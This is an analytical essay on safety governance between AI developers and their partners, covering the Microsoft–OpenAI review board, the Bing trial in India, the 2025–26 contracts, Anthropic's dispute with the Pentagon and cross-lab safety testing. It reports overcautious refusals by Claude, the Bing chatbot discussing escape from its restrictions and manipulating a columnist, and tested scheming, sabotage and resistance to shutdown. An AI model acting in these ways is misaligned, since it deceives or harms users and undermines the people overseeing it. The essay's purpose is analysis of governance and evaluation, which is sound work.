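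The accounts differ about what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft didn't disclose the test to them at the time, which is odd if OpenAI had already advised against it. *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, says Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Another summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says only that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about it. Someone at OpenAI may have known of Microsoft's plans and objected without Altman hearing about it, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

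In the same summary, thezvi also argues that the chatbot's behaviour during the test in India entered the data used to train later models, so the test may have permanently influenced how AI systems behave. Nobody has measured such an effect. Still, if published conversations can end up in training data, ending a test doesn't fully undo it, which is a reason to require approval even for small trials.

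### The warning before the Bing launch

OpenAI also had doubts about the wider launch in February 2023, but Microsoft went ahead with it. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating its technology into Bing too quickly. According to a summary on the website of HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, OpenAI thought the model needed more training.

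Some users soon got hostile or bizarre replies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* describes the chatbot arguing with people and discussing how it might escape its restrictions. The chatbot also tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, and outsiders tricked it into revealing confidential company information. Microsoft had opened the new Bing only to a limited group at that point, so the gradual release reduced the number of people affected.

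The warning is compatible with Shaw's statement that the joint process had approved the early 2023 release. The joint review covered the model, while Microsoft's own review covered the product, so OpenAI could approve GPT-4 and still think that Bing wasn't ready. In that case Microsoft broke no rule when it ignored the warning, because OpenAI was giving advice on Microsoft's decision. If OpenAI had wanted more than an advisory role, it would have needed the right to stop products that used its model.

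### Was it the rule, its enforcement or the reporting that failed?

In India, the main failure seems to have been enforcement. Microsoft described the rule as requiring a review before a model's first release, and a trial on ordinary search users looks like a release even in only one country. That description dates from a year after the test, so an earlier version of the rule may have treated small trials differently. But the New Yorker calls the review "required", and an OpenAI employee at the time called the episode "the breach".

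The rule depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Microsoft ran the search engine and the cloud and evidently already had access to the model, so OpenAI probably couldn't have ended the test without Microsoft's help. The partners could have made the rule harder to break by withholding a new model from Microsoft until the joint board approved it, but this would have made early product development difficult, since Microsoft needed the model to build the product it would test.

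The second failure was that OpenAI's management didn't tell the directors about the breach. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

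As with India, the directors got a poor account of the joint board's work in the winter of 2022. According to both summaries of Hagey's reporting, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. The joint board had evidently kept some record of its decisions, but the directors got their information from the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. McCauley described the problem in a deposition that a jury in Oakland, California, saw in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The joint board could have avoided this by sending its decisions directly to the directors of both companies.

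A later dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's review. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it didn't. The company's top lawyer denied telling Altman this. Particle.news, in *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, reports that Murati gave similar testimony in the Musk case, saying Altman hadn't been truthful about whether a new model needed to go before the board.

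The jointly defined thresholds should have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Two senior executives instead had to rely on a disputed legal opinion, which suggests that the thresholds were unclear for new versions of an approved model, or that nobody was responsible for applying them. thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" and objects to the false statement about the lawyers. Musk's lawyer went further in court, alleging that Altman released the model without a safety review, but a model can skip the joint board and still be tested.

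David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit governance, was asked to assume this allegation was true. He said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right as a matter of governance. If directors judged a skipped review only by whether harm followed, executives would have a reason to skip any review they expected the model to pass.

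According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the India deployment was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. They reinstated him within days, and McCauley and Toner left the board. thezvi argues that the dismissal was about Altman's honesty and management rather than a disagreement over AI risk. On either view, the directors could dismiss their own chief executive but had no comparable power over Microsoft, which had run the test.

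### What the 2025 and 2026 contracts changed

Later announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft give more detail about ownership and payment than about safety. The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI published the main terms (OpenAI, 2025) and announced an amended version the following April (OpenAI, 2026).

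| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI; includes models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
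| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Where customers can reach OpenAI's models by remote connection | Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud; OpenAI's products launch first on Azure in most cases |
| Joint safety review or stop right | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

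The expert panel's known functions were commercial, though it looks like a safety body. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because the declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. The panel kept OpenAI from declaring AGI on its own. The announced terms did not require either company to pause, run a test or add a safeguard once the panel had confirmed that AGI existed.

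The announcement's only explicit safety term is "with appropriate safety guardrails". It doesn't specify who chooses the guardrails or who judges whether they are appropriate. The phrase also seems to apply only to models built after AGI. Suppose OpenAI trained a model that reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks but couldn't do most other human work. The model might be far too dangerous for general release, but the guardrails clause wouldn't apply because the model wouldn't be AGI. A clause tied to the capability thresholds in the companies' policies would cover this case.

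Two other terms in the October agreement could affect safety, although the companies didn't present them as safety measures. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies didn't publish the thresholds, saying only that they were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could also release models with downloadable weights if they met "requisite capability criteria", which the announcement doesn't define. These criteria might keep dangerous models from the public or protect Microsoft's sales.

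In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI were still saying jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it hadn't changed. Two months later, the announcement of the amended contract didn't mention AGI. The payments now had a fixed end date and Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive, so neither depended on AGI any longer. This suggests that the companies had dropped most or all of the AGI clause. The panel might still have had one function, ending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods.

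Whether the guardrails still apply is less clear. Microsoft "will continue to have" its licence until 2032, and that wording could carry over the old condition. But if the amended contract no longer defines AGI, it is unclear when a condition that applies only after AGI would take effect.

### Does the joint board still exist?

In October 2023, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board as active and said it expected the board to evolve. Since then, Microsoft and OpenAI have each described reviews of their own. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an account of its safety practices submitted to an international reporting scheme in April 2025, names several outside organisations that had helped to test its models. They include the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo, but not Microsoft. The report also lists "unclear responsibilities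 in shared accountability models" among the risks that OpenAI watches for when others build on its technology.

Microsoft reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). It is unclear whether Microsoft's frontier policy covers hosted models. The reviews partly fill that possible gap, but a general review might pass a model without rating it against the policy's thresholds.

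Microsoft's own programme has since grown. *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records that from July 2025 to June 2026 Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Microsoft also rewrote its internal standard. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that the new version has separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, and distinguishes between systems Microsoft builds and systems it deploys.

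These accounts are consistent with two separate reviews having replaced the joint one, but they don't prove it, because a company can describe its own process and still take part in a joint one. The companies also have less reason to keep a joint board than they did in 2021. OpenAI now sells through Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft can build its own frontier models, so a board with a veto would give each company power over a rival's releases.

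Separate reviews have an advantage over a joint board if each company can refuse to release the model in its own products. Microsoft could then keep a model off Azure even if OpenAI thought it safe. But neither company could protect the public from the other's mistake. In the India case, if OpenAI had reviewed the model and rejected it, that would have made no difference unless Microsoft had agreed to follow OpenAI's decision.

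### What happens to Microsoft when OpenAI delays a model?

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to delay parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, which raised a practical problem for any partner with rights to the model. OpenAI can stop its own training and keep a model from its own customers, but its contract with Microsoft determines whether it can also keep the model from Microsoft.

The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft unusually broad rights, including rights to model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its research rights also extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. If those rights survived the April amendment, Microsoft may have had a claim to an unreleased model even while OpenAI considered it too dangerous to sell. Microsoft may still not have had a copy, because OpenAI may have handed over weights only at agreed stages. The announced terms don't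 cover delivery during a safety delay.

A delay before release makes customers wait longer for a new model, while a withdrawal after release can cut off a service they already use, as happened to Amazon's customers with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Microsoft's customers got access to Astra in September through a limited programme, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. This is the order we would expect if Microsoft had followed OpenAI's decision, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft had to.

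To remove the doubt, the contract could state that a safety pause by the developer also suspends the partner's right to receive or use the model. Microsoft would probably want a time limit on these pauses, since OpenAI could otherwise withhold a model for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure.

### Amazon, OpenAI and a third company's cloud

OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership in February 2026 that at first also involved Microsoft. OpenAI owned the models, but Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" access to them, in which the system handles each request without memory of earlier ones. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that this applied even to requests arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon. An Amazon customer's request could therefore go to Microsoft's servers.

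The statement allocated hosting, licences and revenue among the companies, but not safety testing. OpenAI would have tested the models under its own policy. Amazon's policy covers only Amazon's own models, so it would not have required a second test. Microsoft had no announced right to veto the work with Amazon, but it may have been able to refuse or cut off a model hosted on its own servers.

The April amendment weakened that power. OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider, though they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If Microsoft refused to host a model because it thought the safeguards were too weak, the refusal would protect Microsoft's own customers and reputation, but OpenAI might still be able to sell the model through Amazon.

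A host can also add safeguards without stopping the release. In 2023 Microsoft offered Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, and turned on its own content filter by default. The filter reduced the risk from customers who used Microsoft's service but had no effect on copies of the model running elsewhere. A safeguard that only one cloud applies has the same weakness when other clouds offer the model, because customers can avoid it by switching. The developer can prevent this by making the safeguard a condition of hosting on every cloud. Anthropic set such a condition for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud.

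## What happens when a partner wants uses that the developer forbids?

A cloud company that dislikes a developer's conditions can decline to host the model. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further in 2026. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from military contracts and subcontracts. A federal court in California found this unlawful in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar action the department had taken under a different law.

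The two sides were arguing about Anthropic's usage policy, not its frontier safety policy.

### How the usage policy reached the military

Anthropic supplied the military largely through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's AWS announced that agencies could use Claude on AWS's cloud inside Palantir's software, which armies and intelligence agencies use to analyse data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best public account of the later arrangement. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, had the department's internal records and sworn statements from both sides. She refers to the intermediaries only as "platform partners", cloud providers and a prime contractor (the company that holds the main government contract).

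| Link in the chain | What it supplied | Terms that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to its platform partners | The trained model | A usage policy for defence work, which the partners agreed to |
| Cloud host | Computers to run the model, and tests of each new version | The same policy, if the host was itself a platform partner |
| Prime contractor to the department | Software or services that include Claude | The contractor's government contract; unclear whether it repeated Anthropic's limits |
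| Department to military users | Access to the finished system | Law, orders and department policy |

Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the department from July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, cited Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor to argue that one disputed use was allowed. For that use, at least, the contractor seems to have passed Anthropic's limits on to the military. If a soldier broke them, Anthropic's claim would normally be against the contractor.

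The defence policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and the monitoring system in Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read, so it could learn of a breach only if someone told it. Commercial users of Claude Fable 5 on AWS, by contrast, had to accept human review.

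Michael said an Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the department. The record doesn't show whether the concern was about ethics, law or the model's reliability. Anthropic took no action and later told the department that it didn't object to the use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. A developer that can't see how customers use its model has few ways to check besides asking, so a contract should say whom it may ask and what happens after it does.

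### Two limits against "all lawful uses"

The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

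Lethal autonomous warfare here means that the model itself could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack are met, and launch a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the first objection, but resolving the second would require new law, or at least a change of mind about what current law should allow.

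On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Until then, the negotiators could in principle have accepted an exception for one supplier, but doing so would now breach the department's own rule.

An attempt at flexibility made matters worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department could call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the bans. Michael later described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably not want to depend on a phone call to a supplier. An exception agreed in advance for a defined type of mission would have avoided that problem.

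Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would treat it either as a danger, by designating it a supply-chain risk, or as indispensable, by invoking the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

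Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

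The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, § 3252 and § 4713. Both let officials exclude a supplier from certain government technology purchases to protect national security. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, found only one earlier use of these powers on the public record.

Michael's four-page risk memo of 2 March contained all the analysis behind the § 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic's risk had grown from a manageable negotiation into "an unacceptable national security threat", citing its contract terms, its supposed approval role, its statements to the press and its question about the operation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

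The companies in the middle of the chain had to respond to a dispute they had no say in. Trade associations told the California court that their members might need to re-engineer their government products. One Anthropic partner switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. After the appeals court's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

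### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In March, Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war.

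The final rulings came four weeks apart. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
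| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Claude's past refusals | A health agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | Built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |
| The question about an operation | One query, with no action taken | Left the department unsure whether Claude would perform |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The department excluded a supplier that refused an essential contract term |
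| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin thought § 3252 concerned hostile, covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She added that the department could have stopped buying from Anthropic. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

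CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority read "manipulate" in the law to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word, read this way, requires a bad motive, and the law doesn't use the word "adversary". What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that this turns ordinary licence terms into security threats.

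Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, deliberate subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat.

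Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so different laws can't explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin had the president's order and Hegseth's announcement before her, and gave great weight to their attacks on the company's "arrogance" and ideology. She also noted that the department had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The majority in Washington focused on the contract term Anthropic had refused. Both accounts have some merit, since the department plainly wanted the term and officials were plainly angry about the publicity. But Lin's account better explains why the government tried to stop companies from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order.

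The courts also differed over notice. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the written determination on 19 March, sixteen days after the document was dated and after the company had sued. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when national security urgently requires immediate action, and the majority was satisfied that the company later had a fair chance to respond.

The rulings protect Anthropic only in part. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. The California ruling still protects Anthropic against the wider measures, including the order to cut all commercial ties. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) records that, shortly after that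 ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so success against one didn't overturn the other.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

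### Is a developer's influence over its model a security risk?

The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent military uses. A developer could do this in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, but Anthropic showed in the California case that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and its lawyers eventually said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

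The developer could also build restrictions into the model before delivery. Anthropic does this by training Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Katsas quoted the company's own accounts of how this training shapes the model's values. A user can break a contractual limit and face the consequences later, but a trained refusal stops the task immediately. Lin's finding that the defence policy was purely contractual doesn't fully answer this point, because a model could refuse a task for reasons that aren't in the contract.

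Finally, the developer could change the next version. Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement, because Claude doesn't update like ordinary software. The department and its cloud providers first test each new model on realistic tasks, but the government feared that those tests might miss a hidden change. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model would remain "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

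The fear of hidden changes has a sound technical basis, but it applies to every developer, since testing can't reveal everything a large model might do. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so only its distrust of Anthropic set the company apart. An openly stated limit seems a weak reason for that distrust, because a developer that planned to sabotage its model would do better to sign the contract without objecting.

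### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. By OpenAI's account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Within days OpenAI added a prohibition on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits.

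These terms cover the same subjects as Anthropic's two bans but work differently. OpenAI's weapons clause forbids only what existing rules already forbid, so the department could accept it and keep every use that was lawful at signing. Anthropic wanted to forbid autonomous killing even where the rules allowed it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". That is too harsh if the contract does hold the department to the rules in force at signing, even if they later change, though the department would still interpret those rules itself in secret operations.

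OpenAI put more weight on practical control. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and have security-cleared staff involved in the work. This gives OpenAI more continuing influence over its models than Anthropic had over a model it had delivered and couldn't see. If a developer's influence were the department's main concern, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The department could reply that a company which has accepted all lawful uses has less reason to obstruct them. That reply makes sense, but it means the risk comes from the disagreement about uses, not from the technology.

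Less is public about the other two companies' terms. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly lists mass domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as uses the system isn't intended for. It also reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If that description is accurate, Google recorded its concerns but gave up the means to act on them, while OpenAI kept some control over safeguards.

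### May a supplier refuse a lawful use?

The department first appeals to democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but nobody elected Anthropic. A military that buys from many suppliers also can't easily plan an operation around each company's list of forbidden uses. Refusing a task can also lead to deaths, and Michael warned that a failure of the software could put soldiers in danger.

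Anthropic replies that it never claimed the right to decide what the military does. It only declined to provide a particular tool for two purposes, and the department could buy another. The refusal therefore made those uses harder, rather than preventing them as a veto would. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers supports this, as do Amodei's repeated offers to help move the department to a different model.

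The difference shrinks once the customer depends on the product. Contractors had built Claude into their systems, and even the officials who called it a threat allowed six months to remove it. If every leading developer adopted the same two limits, the military would have no frontier model for those tasks, and the companies would have made a decision that normally belongs to Congress. Lawfare accepts that Claude raised real concerns about supplier reliability but argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

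Anthropic has a stronger argument on safety. A developer knows from its tests where a model fails, and a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use. An aircraft manufacturer that says a plane can't fly safely above a certain height isn't interfering with military command. This argument works well for autonomous weapons but is weaker for surveillance, where much of Anthropic's objection was that AI would work so well that laws written before it existed wouldn't limit it adequately. That part of the objection was a political judgement. It may be a good one, and companies are generally free to act on such views when they choose their customers, but expertise in AI doesn't give Anthropic special authority to make it.

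I don't think either position justifies everything its supporters might want. The case for democratic control supports a right to buy elsewhere, and perhaps to insist that contractors do the same for military work, but not a right to punish the supplier's civilian business. The developer's right to refuse is strongest before the customer builds the model into its systems, and weakest during an operation that the contract allows.

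### Why the stricter rule fails here

Following the stricter policy wouldn't have satisfied both Anthropic and the department, because the department wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use, while Anthropic's policy required one that ruled out two of those uses. Even if the military never intended to use Claude for either purpose, and so would have stayed within Anthropic's limits in practice, the contract terms would still have been incompatible.

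The two sides didn't agree on which policy was safer. Anthropic worried about a model that kills the wrong person or is used to watch a whole population, while the department worried about one that stops working in combat. A clause such as "the stricter safety rule applies" would have restarted the argument, because each side could claim that its own rule was the stricter one.

When national armies fight together and one government forbids what another allows, they can give the forbidden task to a different country's forces. The department could have divided its work in a similar way, using Claude for intelligence analysis and another model for autonomous weapons. But its January order ruled this out by requiring every contract to allow every lawful use, so either one side had to give way or the two had to stop working together. The government's orders ended the relationship, but they also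 required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the department for up to six months, even though the department had just called the company a threat to national security.

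## How do partners share safety tests, and what stops them?

An agreement about whose policy applies is of little use to a partner that can't see the test results. Suppose a contract requires both companies to pause when their joint model reaches either one's capability threshold. If only one company runs the tests, the other has to trust it to report when a threshold is reached. AI companies have tried several ways of sharing evidence, including testing each other's models and letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Most of these attempts have been narrow, mainly because the companies are also competitors.

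### What partners can share

| What one partner shares | What the other learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Which abilities the tester looks for, and how | The developer trains on the questions and later scores look too good; some questions contain dangerous information |
| Scores | How often the model passed or failed | The recipient misreads a number that came without its test conditions |
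| Raw transcripts | What the model did, and whether the grading was fair | Dangerous answers, private data or successful methods of attack leak |
| Access to the model | Anything the partner's own tests can find | The partner copies the model's abilities or exploits its weaknesses; with the weights, it can also alter the model |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in real use, and whether the safeguards worked | Lawsuits, bad publicity, and disclosure of security flaws before anyone has fixed them |

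Test scores are easier to share than transcripts but harder to check. A transcript lets the partner see why the model failed a dangerous task. If the model tried but lacked the skill, it may be safe for now. If it refused, someone could remove the refusal by fine-tuning, and the partner needs to know that before receiving the weights.

Incident reports provide evidence that tests can't, because real users do things testers didn't think of. Drug companies that develop a medicine together exchange reports of side effects for this reason.

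### Why a partner can't simply adopt a score

Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results, partly because one tries harder. If a dangerous request has a chance $p$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$ is 2%, a tester who tries once will almost certainly report that the model refused, while one who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once. A more skilful tester would also find prompts that raise $p$.

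Test results also depend on the tools a model can use. A model that can run code and browse the web may complete a cyberattack that it could only describe in a plain conversation. If a developer tests the model without tools and its partner builds it into a product that has them, the developer's score will understate the product's risk. A score for one version of the model doesn't carry over to a new version either.

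Safeguards can change a test's result even when everything else is the same. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, work outside the model. A test with the filters on measures the risk from ordinary customers, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got around them. A cloud host that serves customers through the filters needs the result with them on, but a partner that will hold the weights needs both results, because it could run the model without the filters.

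A partner can still use a score if it comes with the exact model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the grading rules. The number of runs matters even for a perfect result. If a model passes all of $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level, or about 5% after 60 tests.

The partners can also run separate tests and compare the results. The American and British AI safety institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model. This takes more work than adopting someone else's score, but testing methods are unsettled enough to justify a second opinion. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many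 open questions about the science and the independence of the people who practise it.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on 27 August. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. The results therefore apply more to the models than to the products customers used.

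Anthropic put the models in simulated situations that gave them a chance to assist misuse, flatter a deluded user, sabotage a task or protect themselves from shutdown. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

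OpenAI's report (copy at Longterm Wiki) covers tests of whether models follow system instructions, resist attempts to get around the rules, answer factual questions accurately, and scheme. On the accuracy tests, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes Claude as more cautious and OpenAI's models as more responsive but possibly less accurate.

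Such a refusal rate shows how misleading a single score can be. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong. Its error rate is 10% of all questions but 33% of the questions it answered. A partner building a medical product might care about the second figure, because its users would see only the answers. (The 10 wrong answers are invented for the illustration.)

OpenAI used 13 scenarios from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research to test for scheming, meaning that a model lies, deliberately underperforms or works against its instructions. The average scheming rate was below 25% for every model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had both the highest and the lowest rates. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so a partner can't infer from these rates how often a model would scheme in ordinary use.

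Each company benefited mainly from facing questions its own staff hadn't thought of. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports Anthropic's explanation that testers can design scenarios in far more ways than one team could try. The main weakness, as Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out, was that the companies tested only models already on the market. A bad result could lead a company to correct or withdraw a model, but it came too late to delay the release.

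### The agreement the two companies abandoned

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic considered making the arrangement legally binding, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a series of tests for flaws and dangers earlier that year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

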